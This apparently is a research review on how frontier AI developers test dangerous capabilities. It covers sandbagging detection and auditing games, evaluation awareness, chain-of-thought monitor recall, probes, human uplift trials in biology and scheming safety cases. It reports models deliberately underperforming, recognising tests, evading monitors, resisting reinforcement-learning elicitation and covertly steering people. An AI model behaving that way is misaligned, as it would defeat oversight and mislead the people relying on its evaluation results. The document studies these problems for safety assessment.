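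To study detection, researchers need models known to hide an ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by password-locking them, that is, training them to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to measure the full ability, then check how much of it a given method recovers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations recovers locked abilities well, as did *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). Hofstätter and colleagues also had some success recovering them by training models not to refuse.

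In 2024, Tice and colleagues instead added random noise to a model's weights. Noise usually makes an ordinary model worse but sometimes improves a sandbagging model, apparently by disrupting whatever suppresses the ability. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this on models instructed to underperform, the best score with noise was typically about double the score without it. On password-locked models the gain averaged only 9%, compared with 4% on tasks where the models were not sandbagging. The individual results overlapped so much that a gain on one task would be poor evidence of sandbagging.

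### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran the most thorough test of sandbagging detection so far. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to find them. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. For comparison, it had a weaker model that it knew to be harmless. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at at least 90% for both sandbaggers and at most 50% for the rest, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

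| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on capture-the-flag challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd verbal habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the weaker comparison model | 95% | 95% |

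The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. In its first report, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning conditions, but exaggeration doesn't explain why the team picked the wrong models.

The blue team's most instructive mistake was about Yew. The red team had padded the comparison model with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so they were suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, as weak models do. Evaluators who expect a new model to beat its predecessor could easily misread a low score in the same way.

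In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one sandbagger by reading transcripts and accused no harmless model. Those sandbaggers had learned from instructions to underperform and sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, whereas Cedar and Oak had learned to perform like a real weaker model. With ten models across both rounds and a single blue team, the game is too small to give a detection rate. It also resembles a dishonest developer more than a model with its own motive, because the red team trained the behaviour in directly. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might leave more traces.

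### Does the model recognise the test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that evaluation awareness is a problem because test results lose their validity if models behave differently in tests than in use. This awareness seems to be increasing. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run at OpenAI.

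Figures for 2026 models come from *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), from *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Sign of awareness and setting | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model's own words, one alignment evaluation | About 9% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
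| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal activity, main behavioural tests | About 29% | *Evaluation Awareness* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning, simulated coding work | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, simulated coding work | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |

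At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's rate in Apollo's tests was 50.6%. Rates from different settings are not comparable, but Astra showed more awareness than the older model within each setting. Anthropic's models mostly show the same trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 put such awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, notes a similar rise for that model, although one of Anthropic's automated audits suggested the opposite, a result the company believes is wrong.

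Counting only what a model writes probably underestimates how often it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements of Claude's internal activity, which was consistent with test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to the research.

It is less clear whether awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A third altered awareness inside the models, and the size and direction of the effect varied by model.

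Most of this evidence concerns alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave. Recognising such a test can be enough to make the result unreliable, because the model may behave less well when it isn't being tested. Capability tests are different because a model can recognise one and still try its best. Any strong model can probably tell that a capture-the-flag challenge is an exercise, but if it tries its best, the score is a fair measure of what it can do. Recognition casts serious doubt on a claim that a model can't do something only if there is also reason to think the model tries less hard when it recognises a test.

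Evaluation awareness affects the claim indirectly, by making the results of alignment evaluations unreliable. A developer may cite honest behaviour in those evaluations as evidence that its model wouldn't sandbag. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of baseline runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of the model's awareness and the three days available for testing.

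Anti-scheming training teaches models not to deceive their developers. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that OpenAI and Apollo found this training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may come from models recognising the tests. Li and colleagues' benchmark at least lets evaluators measure how easily models can recognise a particular test, so they can choose or redesign their tests accordingly.

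### Training on demonstrations

Evaluators can account for open refusals without investigating the model's motive. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. The method does not correct for wrong answers given without a refusal.

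For those, the best evidence so far comes from fine-tuning. In the auditing game, the blue team trained the suspect model on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task that the suspect struggled with. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, and the largest gains came where it had been underperforming the most. The blue team ran out of time to do this for Oak on capture-the-flag challenges, but Taylor and colleagues did it afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

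The method was an imperfect detector because harmless models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab by 10 points on hard science questions, and most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always plays the same way and a model can repeat the winning moves. As with ordinary under-elicitation, this matters less to an evaluator who only needs an upper limit on ability, because the evaluator would report the score after training either way. That score may be somewhat too high, since Oak's password unlocked only 13 points and the demonstration probably taught it something as well.

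Fine-tuning on a task removes most of the doubt about that task, at least for models like these, but the effect doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks. Training Cedar on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on capture-the-flag, didn't improve at it after training on other tasks. Training against refusals failed on both models, despite its earlier successes. An evaluator therefore needs a demonstration for each kind of task, and for open-ended research there may be no good example answer to use.

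Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of training the model to copy examples, could fill that gap, but a model might resist it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively. These models then resisted attempts to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about doing the same when they had enough information about their training. Neither result shows a frontier model resisting training of its own accord, but they make a failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability than a failure after training on demonstrations.

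Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model with a reason to underperform, but they still recommend that developers train on demonstrations for now.

### Consistency across tests

A model that sandbagged clumsily would leave an odd pattern of scores. It might solve hard problems but miss easy ones, or score below its predecessor in a single subject. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that major sandbagging would be very hard to disguise across so many separate tests with established baselines, and that the model would have to be much smarter to manage it.

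GPT-6 Astra's results are evidence against broad sandbagging. It solved 99.2% of the challenges in a reverse engineering test, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its cyber scores helped put it in OpenAI's highest risk category. A model trying to look harmless in general would be very unlikely to produce those results. They don't rule out narrow sandbagging in another subject, such as biology or AI research.

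A score far below chance on a multiple-choice test would be close to proof that the model underperformed on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that clinical psychologists use this pattern to catch patients who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores about as well as chance, so someone who scores far below it must know the right answers and be avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and the probability of 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000. However, when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers, so they did not score far below chance.

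A score above chance doesn't count against sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Someone who saw only the lower score would find nothing strange about it. Cedar, the sandbagger that the blue team wanted to deploy, also had unremarkable scores. Consistent scores rule out clumsy sandbagging, but the model could still be underperforming evenly or in one small area.

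### Reading the model's reasoning

The model in the 2024 mathematics study revealed that it was underperforming on purpose by writing down its reason. Developers now search for similar statements in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An AI reviewer examined 1,000 transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview's evaluations, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the model. People then checked 20 transcripts that the reviewer had flagged, and one showed possible sandbagging.

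How reassuring that is depends on the reviewer's recall, the share of real cases it catches. If it catches nearly all of them, sandbagging is rare, but if it catches only one in ten, we would expect a single hit from about ten cases. Anthropic did remove one related doubt, that the written reasoning contains a hidden code. When it retrained one model on paraphrased reasoning and another on the original wording, both solved about 86% of mathematics problems, compared with 16% when the reasoning was left empty. Most of the useful information was therefore in the plain meaning of the words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that monitoring still misses reasoning that a model never writes down.

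In September 2026, OpenAI directly measured recall, the share of sandbagged answers a monitor catches, for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It told each model to underperform, removed the instruction from the record, and asked a monitoring model to identify the sandbagged answers from the reasoning alone. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught under 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers on WMDP and nearly 100% of Sol's. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which has access to actions as well as reasoning, caught almost no sandbagging on WMDP by either model, even when OpenAI hadn't told them to hide it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

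Other measurements support this conclusion. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its own reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

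This result has limits. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was monitored but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught about as much sandbagging as before. Astra also failed to conceal long reasoning. When OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out the steps, a monitor that could see the whole record always noticed. So if a model had to reason at length about when and how to underperform, its developer would have a good chance of seeing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors.

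OpenAI found another weakness in the tests that measure how readable a model's reasoning is. In one such test, Astra became harder to monitor when told to, but did not become easier to monitor when told to do that. A sandbagging model could therefore lower its score on these tests, although OpenAI's main concern is that false conclusions from them would make developers overconfident about their monitors. Deliberate underperformance is therefore a possible defeater for the evidence against sandbagging, as it is for the capability scores.

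Several safety experts told Fortune that Astra's design could set a precedent for models whose reasoning nobody can read (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, but it hasn't yet found what did. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* forecasts that in about a year, developers will no longer be able to rely on written reasoning as they do now. Developers who rely on such evidence today would be wise to repeat the recall test for every new model.

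### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that detects patterns in a model's internal activity associated with, for example, deception. It doesn't rely on what the model writes. In the auditing game, probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. Their deception scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the harmless comparison model on many tests. Analysis after the game found that Cedar's scores were also higher without the password than with it, a comparison the blue team couldn't make because it never had the password.

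During the game, the blue team saw that Cedar's scores were high but didn't trust the probes, because they also reacted to harmless habits such as Baobab's double negatives. The team couldn't establish whether the probes were detecting deception or something correlated with it. It tested them by telling each model to underperform and checking whether the probe's score rose. Oak's didn't, so the team discarded that probe. This check, which is Kaur's positive control applied to a detector, prevented false reassurance but left the team with no internal evidence about Oak.

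Anthropic used a related method on Claude Mythos Preview during training. It identified internal features linked to concepts such as deception and evaluation awareness, flagged transcripts in which they were unusually active, and reviewed the most worrying ones. A feature for "strategic manipulation" became active as the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be graded. Developers can use this method to find misbehaviour that the text alone might not reveal. But the features are hard to interpret. In some experiments, strengthening a feature linked to a forbidden action made the model refuse instead of act. A second tool, which describes internal activity in words, sometimes invents details.

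*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on trained to make a model report behaviours it has learned. With the add-on, AISI's two sandbagging models reported sandbagging-like behaviour in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. The responses did not identify what the two models were actually doing. A sandbagger is thus about twice as likely to give such a report, so a single report would raise a 10% suspicion of sandbagging to about 19%.

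Simply asking the model is worse. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Three made no false confessions, but Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 6. One false confession was to sandbagging on capture-the-flag challenges when tools are available. Oak is a modified Llama-3.3-70B that really does this, so the same confession from Oak would not prove that it sandbags.

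All these methods can raise or lower suspicion of sandbagging, and they cover reasoning the model doesn't write out. None yet has an error rate that would let a developer rule out sandbagging in a frontier model when a probe detects nothing.

### Implausible, or not yet ruled out?

Some evaluators think they can show that sandbagging by current models is implausible enough to set aside. In nearly all documented cases, the model was told to sandbag, given a motive to do so, or specially trained. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models, without such training, would probably not sandbag undetectably, though they give no strong assurance of this. To avoid detection, a model would have to recognise the right tests and judge how far to lower its score, without leaving evidence of either in its reasoning. Astra also violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in most of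 OpenAI's tests.

The opposing view is that nobody has shown sandbagging to be absent, and that failing to find it means little when the detectors work so poorly. thezvi doubts that a model could disguise major sandbagging, but also thinks that a misaligned model would pass every evaluation using relatively simple strategies if it settled on them during training without anyone noticing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that Anthropic's AI evaluators are largely from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

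Much of this dispute depends on whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues expressed their confidence in December 2025, nine months before OpenAI reported how much Astra can do without written reasoning. The argument that sandbagging is implausible is weaker for Astra than it was for earlier models, although there is no evidence that Astra sandbags of its own accord. The argument is also much stronger against sandbagging on every test than against slightly lowering the score on a few.

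A slightly reduced score matters most near a threshold. OpenAI rates Astra below its High level for AI self-improvement, partly because the model fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's research, which is below OpenAI's warning level. Each bug is worth 2.4 points, so holding back on a few could affect the result. OpenAI's researchers had already fixed these bugs, so the company could fine-tune a copy of Astra on demonstrations based on some of the fixes, then test it on the remaining bugs. Demonstrations in someone else's style can disrupt a reasoning model, so a lower score afterwards would be hard to interpret. A much higher score would show that 78% understated what Astra can do, whether or not it had held back on purpose.

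## Does failing the test mean the model could not help cause harm?

The ten failures in the cyber test may be genuine, meaning that the software worked, the evaluators tried everything an attacker would try, and the model performed as well as it could. The developer still has to argue that the model would also fail on real networks, and that the risk is therefore acceptable. Doubts about either inference are undercutting defeaters.

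### When the task differs from the activity

Failing a proxy task rules out the harm only if the harm requires the skill tested, and statistics can't show whether it does. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set. Real settings may also allow approaches that the test didn't, so a model can do better in use than it did in the test.

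A proxy can also measure the wrong part of the activity. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, beat the larger Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. But Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, and Anthropic still rates it below both models at helping to develop new biological weapons. An evaluator who tested only prediction would have raised a false alarm by ranking Haiku 5.5 as the most dangerous of the three. It would be more dangerous to clear a model because it failed at prediction, since an attacker could give it specialised software that does the predicting.

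Evaluators often break a dangerous activity into component skills and test each one. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that narrowly fails every component test can look safe, even though adding instructions and examples to its prompt might let it pass them all. They also think a model that is worse than a human expert could still enable new kinds of attack through automation.

### A model that fails alone can still help someone

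Most misuse would involve a person and a model working together, so the relevant quantity is uplift, the difference the model makes to the person's chance of success. One way to express it is as a ratio:

*uplift = P(success | person with the model) / P(success | person without it)*

A model that scores zero on a whole task can still greatly help a person complete it. In a made-up example, a harmful project needs a correct plan and careful laboratory work. The model produces a correct plan 90% of the time but cannot do the laboratory work, so it never succeeds alone. A novice finds a correct plan only 5% of the time and manages the laboratory work 55% of the time, so the novice alone succeeds about 3% of the time. Together they succeed about half the time, which makes the novice 18 times as likely to succeed with the model's help.

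Measuring uplift requires human participants, which makes it slow and expensive. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that, of seven leading developers, only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial tested whether Claude helped people write a plan, which is still only a proxy for whether it would help them carry one out.

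### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks.

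Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

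Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly hindering people, greatly helping them, or anything in between. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

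After seeing that so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. A developer who cited this trial to show that AI gives novices no help would therefore be citing weak evidence that it does help. The trial better supports the narrower claim that the help was probably not enormous.

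The trial was also too small for the actual success rates. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference, taken alone, is therefore weak evidence against either effect. It was about 1.5 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds, and about 3.5 times as probable as if it tripled them.

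### Which doubts the null result survives

A developer might use the trial to support the claim that a frontier model cannot substantially help a novice with the laboratory work needed to make a virus. The table lists the main doubts about using the trial this way.

| Doubt | Eliminated? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written tests miss hands-on skill | Yes | Participants worked in a real laboratory |
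| The model could help a person even if it fails alone | Yes | The trial compared people with and without models |
| Safety filters blocked the help | Yes | The models ran without safety classifiers |
| The human baseline was arbitrary | Yes | The internet group did the same tasks at the same time |
| Assessors favoured one group | Yes | They did not know who was in which group |
| The internet group secretly used AI | Yes | Four people reported occasional use, and excluding them changed no conclusion |
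| Too few people succeeded to reveal an effect | No | Nine completions in total |
| Participants used the models badly | No | 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis |
| The tasks were unlike a real project | No | Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together |
| Real attackers have more time, training or help | No | Participants worked alone for four hours a day |
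| The models are out of date | No | Nearly all dated from mid-2025 |

The Baconian count is 6|11, and the six eliminated doubts include some that defeat almost every benchmark.

The doubt about how well people used the models is hard to judge. Participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped. But the heavy users may have lacked the knowledge to ask good questions or notice wrong answers, and their only training was a four-hour introduction. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. For the DNA task, the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could avoid these errors even if the users stayed the same.

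The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. These steps would make a real project harder, so failure in the easier trial supports the claim. But they also consist largely of research and planning, where a model might help most, so leaving them out weakens the support. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Novices using a chat window aren't the worst case, and the trial did not test trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask for what they need.

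### Pass marks and human baselines

When evaluators have no measurement of what people can do, they often ask experts, as the cyber template allows. The trial shows that such estimates can be badly wrong. Subject experts and forecasters with strong track records overestimated how many participants would complete the core sequence, predicting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group. For cell culture, the researchers underestimated novices. People usually learn it from a mentor, and the researchers had expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves. A safety case that relied on hands-on cell culture as a barrier would therefore have had weak support.

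Comparisons with experts can also be hard to interpret. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compares models with human specialists on virology and other biology questions, but each specialist often answers only some of the questions. Refusals complicate comparisons between models. On two of SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher than an unreleased model on the ones they answered. Whether they or the unreleased model scores higher overall depends on how evaluators count the refusals.

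Even a careful comparison with experts may not show whether a model could help a novice cause harm. On a LAB-Bench test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% and human experts with internet access scored about 79%, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Scoring four points below experts doesn't show that a model is safe in a novice's hands, because a novice might gain a lot from an adviser well below expert level. The more useful comparison is with whatever other help the novice could get.

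Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful. Their pooled estimate for the core sequence was a 1.32-fold increase. That would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to 8.7%, or about 21 extra successes if a thousand people tried and a fifth of one if ten did. Whether the same ratio is tolerable or alarming therefore depends on how many people would attempt the harm and how bad a success would be, so it can't be judged from a biology score alone.

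A developer can at least state its pass mark. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems its staff had solved, and it thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. The 85% is a judgement, but outsiders can dispute it and can see that the model scored well below it. Developers may be moving away from such clear thresholds, however. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company's 2026 safety policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

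### What users have that the test lacked

Evaluators test a model with a particular set of tools, documents and time limits. Users then connect it to databases, let it keep notes for weeks, give it manuals and combine it with other models. In the biology trial, participants could switch between three companies' models or use several at once. A real attacker could do the same, getting a plan from one model and troubleshooting help from another. A developer that tests only its own model would miss any harm that requires combining models.

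In some ways, the test is stricter than ordinary use. Anthropic runs its dangerous-capability evaluations without the safeguards that protect its products, so a typical user gets less help than the evaluators did. That is a good reason to trust a low score more, but it doesn't make up for tools missing from the test. A machine that does the pipetting, for example, means a novice's lack of manual skill is no longer a barrier. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once developers add easier interfaces or software that automates laboratory work.

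Evaluators can address this by listing the differences and asking which could raise the score. For the cyber test, these might be a database of known vulnerabilities, saved notes from earlier attempts, and a person who can answer questions when the model gets stuck. Evaluators can then add each one and rerun the test. Nobody can finish the list for a general-purpose model, but a developer can monitor how customers use it and retest when customers start using a tool that wasn't in the evaluation. The same check also suits tests of a model's own conduct, such as Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness.

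### How long a result lasts

Even a perfect evaluation describes one model at one time. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Newer systems built for biology have since reduced errors in sequence analysis and laboratory protocols, which had held participants back. The results still hold for the models the participants used, but they are now weak evidence about the models available in late 2026.

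Benchmarks can become useless even faster. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and o1-preview's near-expert result followed in September. Transformer also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His forecast was too broad, because Anthropic still makes an inability argument about novel weapons, but it held up well for known ones. Anthropic now treats even its small Haiku 5.5 as able to give someone with a basic technical background significant help in making known weapons.

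A test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because of better elicitation or changes outside AI, such as the arrival of cheap laboratory robots. Developers could attach conditions to each claim, such as the tools it assumes and the events that would require a new test.

The tests that give the best evidence are the hardest to repeat for each new model. The biology trial took eight weeks, excluding preparation and analysis, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in September and early October 2026. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic used only automated biology tests because the model was not at the frontier. This is a reasonable way to save effort if a model that is weaker overall is also weaker at the dangerous task, but Haiku 5.5's result on RNA prediction shows that this isn't always true.

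### How Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns developing new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

For CB-1, Anthropic no longer claims that its models lack the capability to help cause harm. It cannot easily say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold, so it assumes that its recent models do and adds filters that block dangerous requests in real time. This is a sensible response to doubts that nobody can remove with reasonable effort, because it protects people whether or not the models pass the threshold.

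For CB-2, Anthropic still claims inability, and its argument depends on an earlier model. Expert red-teamers had found Mythos 5.1 weak at producing new ideas, strategic judgement and technical calibration, and Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic then found that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations and shared its disqualifying weaknesses. Opus 5.5 struggled to generate new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. However, the system card reports a lack of improvement only on "several of the weaknesses", so Opus 5.5 may have improved on others.

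This argument removes some doubts. Anthropic ran the tests without its product safeguards, so those safeguards can't explain the failures. Experts examined the model's work directly, which is better evidence of its research ability than a benchmark score. They also described how the model fails, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether it scored just above or just below a pass mark.

Failing the test is weaker evidence that the model could not help a capable person. Anthropic's assessment of the previous Opus model said its weaknesses were unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi doubts that these would matter much, since a skilled user could correct them. With Opus 5.5, a trained scientist could read the full paper instead of the abstract and catch many of the errors that a layperson would miss. The weaknesses are good evidence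 that the model can't replace an expert, but they don't show how much faster an expert could work with it.

Whether that gap matters depends on what CB-2 means, and its meaning has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes an earlier version focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer version, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes. On a plain reading, though, substituting for the best specialists is much harder than helping a team that already has experts. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below CB-2, so being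 below the threshold does not mean a model can't give serious help.

Mythos 5.1 might also have scored higher with better elicitation. In one test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave it a budget of a million tokens, while scores in AISI's cyber tests were still rising at 50 million. Biology may behave differently, and a larger budget might not help if the model lacks new ideas, but Anthropic could find out by plotting the score against the budget. The expert judgements are harder to check. Only three experts assessed Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons, and nobody has a model known to be above CB-2 to use as a positive control. Anthropic could instead mix in work by human specialists, hide who produced each piece, and see whether the reviewers rate the specialists' work above the model's.

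Outside testing does not fill this gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the company Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested the model before release. Its summary cites METR's findings to support its conclusion about automated AI research, but for novel weapons it cites only the expert red-teaming and Anthropic's own evaluations.

Any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would also affect the judgements about three other models. Anthropic relied on its judgement of Mythos 5.1 when it assessed Opus 5.5, and then placed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 below CB-2 because they were less capable than models it had already cleared. The four inability claims are therefore open to many of the same doubts, so their agreement adds little support.

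A mistaken claim of inability would matter more for Sonnet 5.5 than for Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded safeguards that restrict biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses, so its release does not depend on the inability claim alone. Sonnet 5.5 has only the narrower safeguards, because Anthropic estimates that its ability to help develop new weapons is well below that of Opus 5.5. Since the safety argument for Sonnet 5.5 relies more on this estimate, the estimate deserves at least as close a search for defeaters as the corresponding judgement about Opus 5.5.

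## What did outside reviewers find when they searched real cases for defeaters?

Outside reviewers have less incentive to stop looking for defeaters early than a developer searching its own argument, but they usually know less about the model. Two groups have published searches of whole arguments about real models. One worked almost entirely from public documents about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other, METR, had private access to Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6.

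### Google DeepMind's case

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case about scheming. A model schemes if it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They describe it as an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Such an argument does not require showing that the model has good aims, which would be harder.

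The case has two branches. The first holds that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness here means knowing how developers train, deploy and oversee language models, using that knowledge to pursue a goal, and seeking out more of it. The second branch holds that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. With S for stealth and A for awareness, the reasoning is:

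- Severe harm requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

To support the first branch, Google DeepMind cited experts on the need for situational awareness. For stealth, it argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It also described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

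The evidence for the second branch came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests covered skills such as removing the traces of a forbidden action, getting past an automated monitor, and steering a person's decision unnoticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding covert tasks and failed widely on the awareness tests. But the stealth results were mixed. Models did better than humans on two of the five tests, and in the test of steering decisions, they swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

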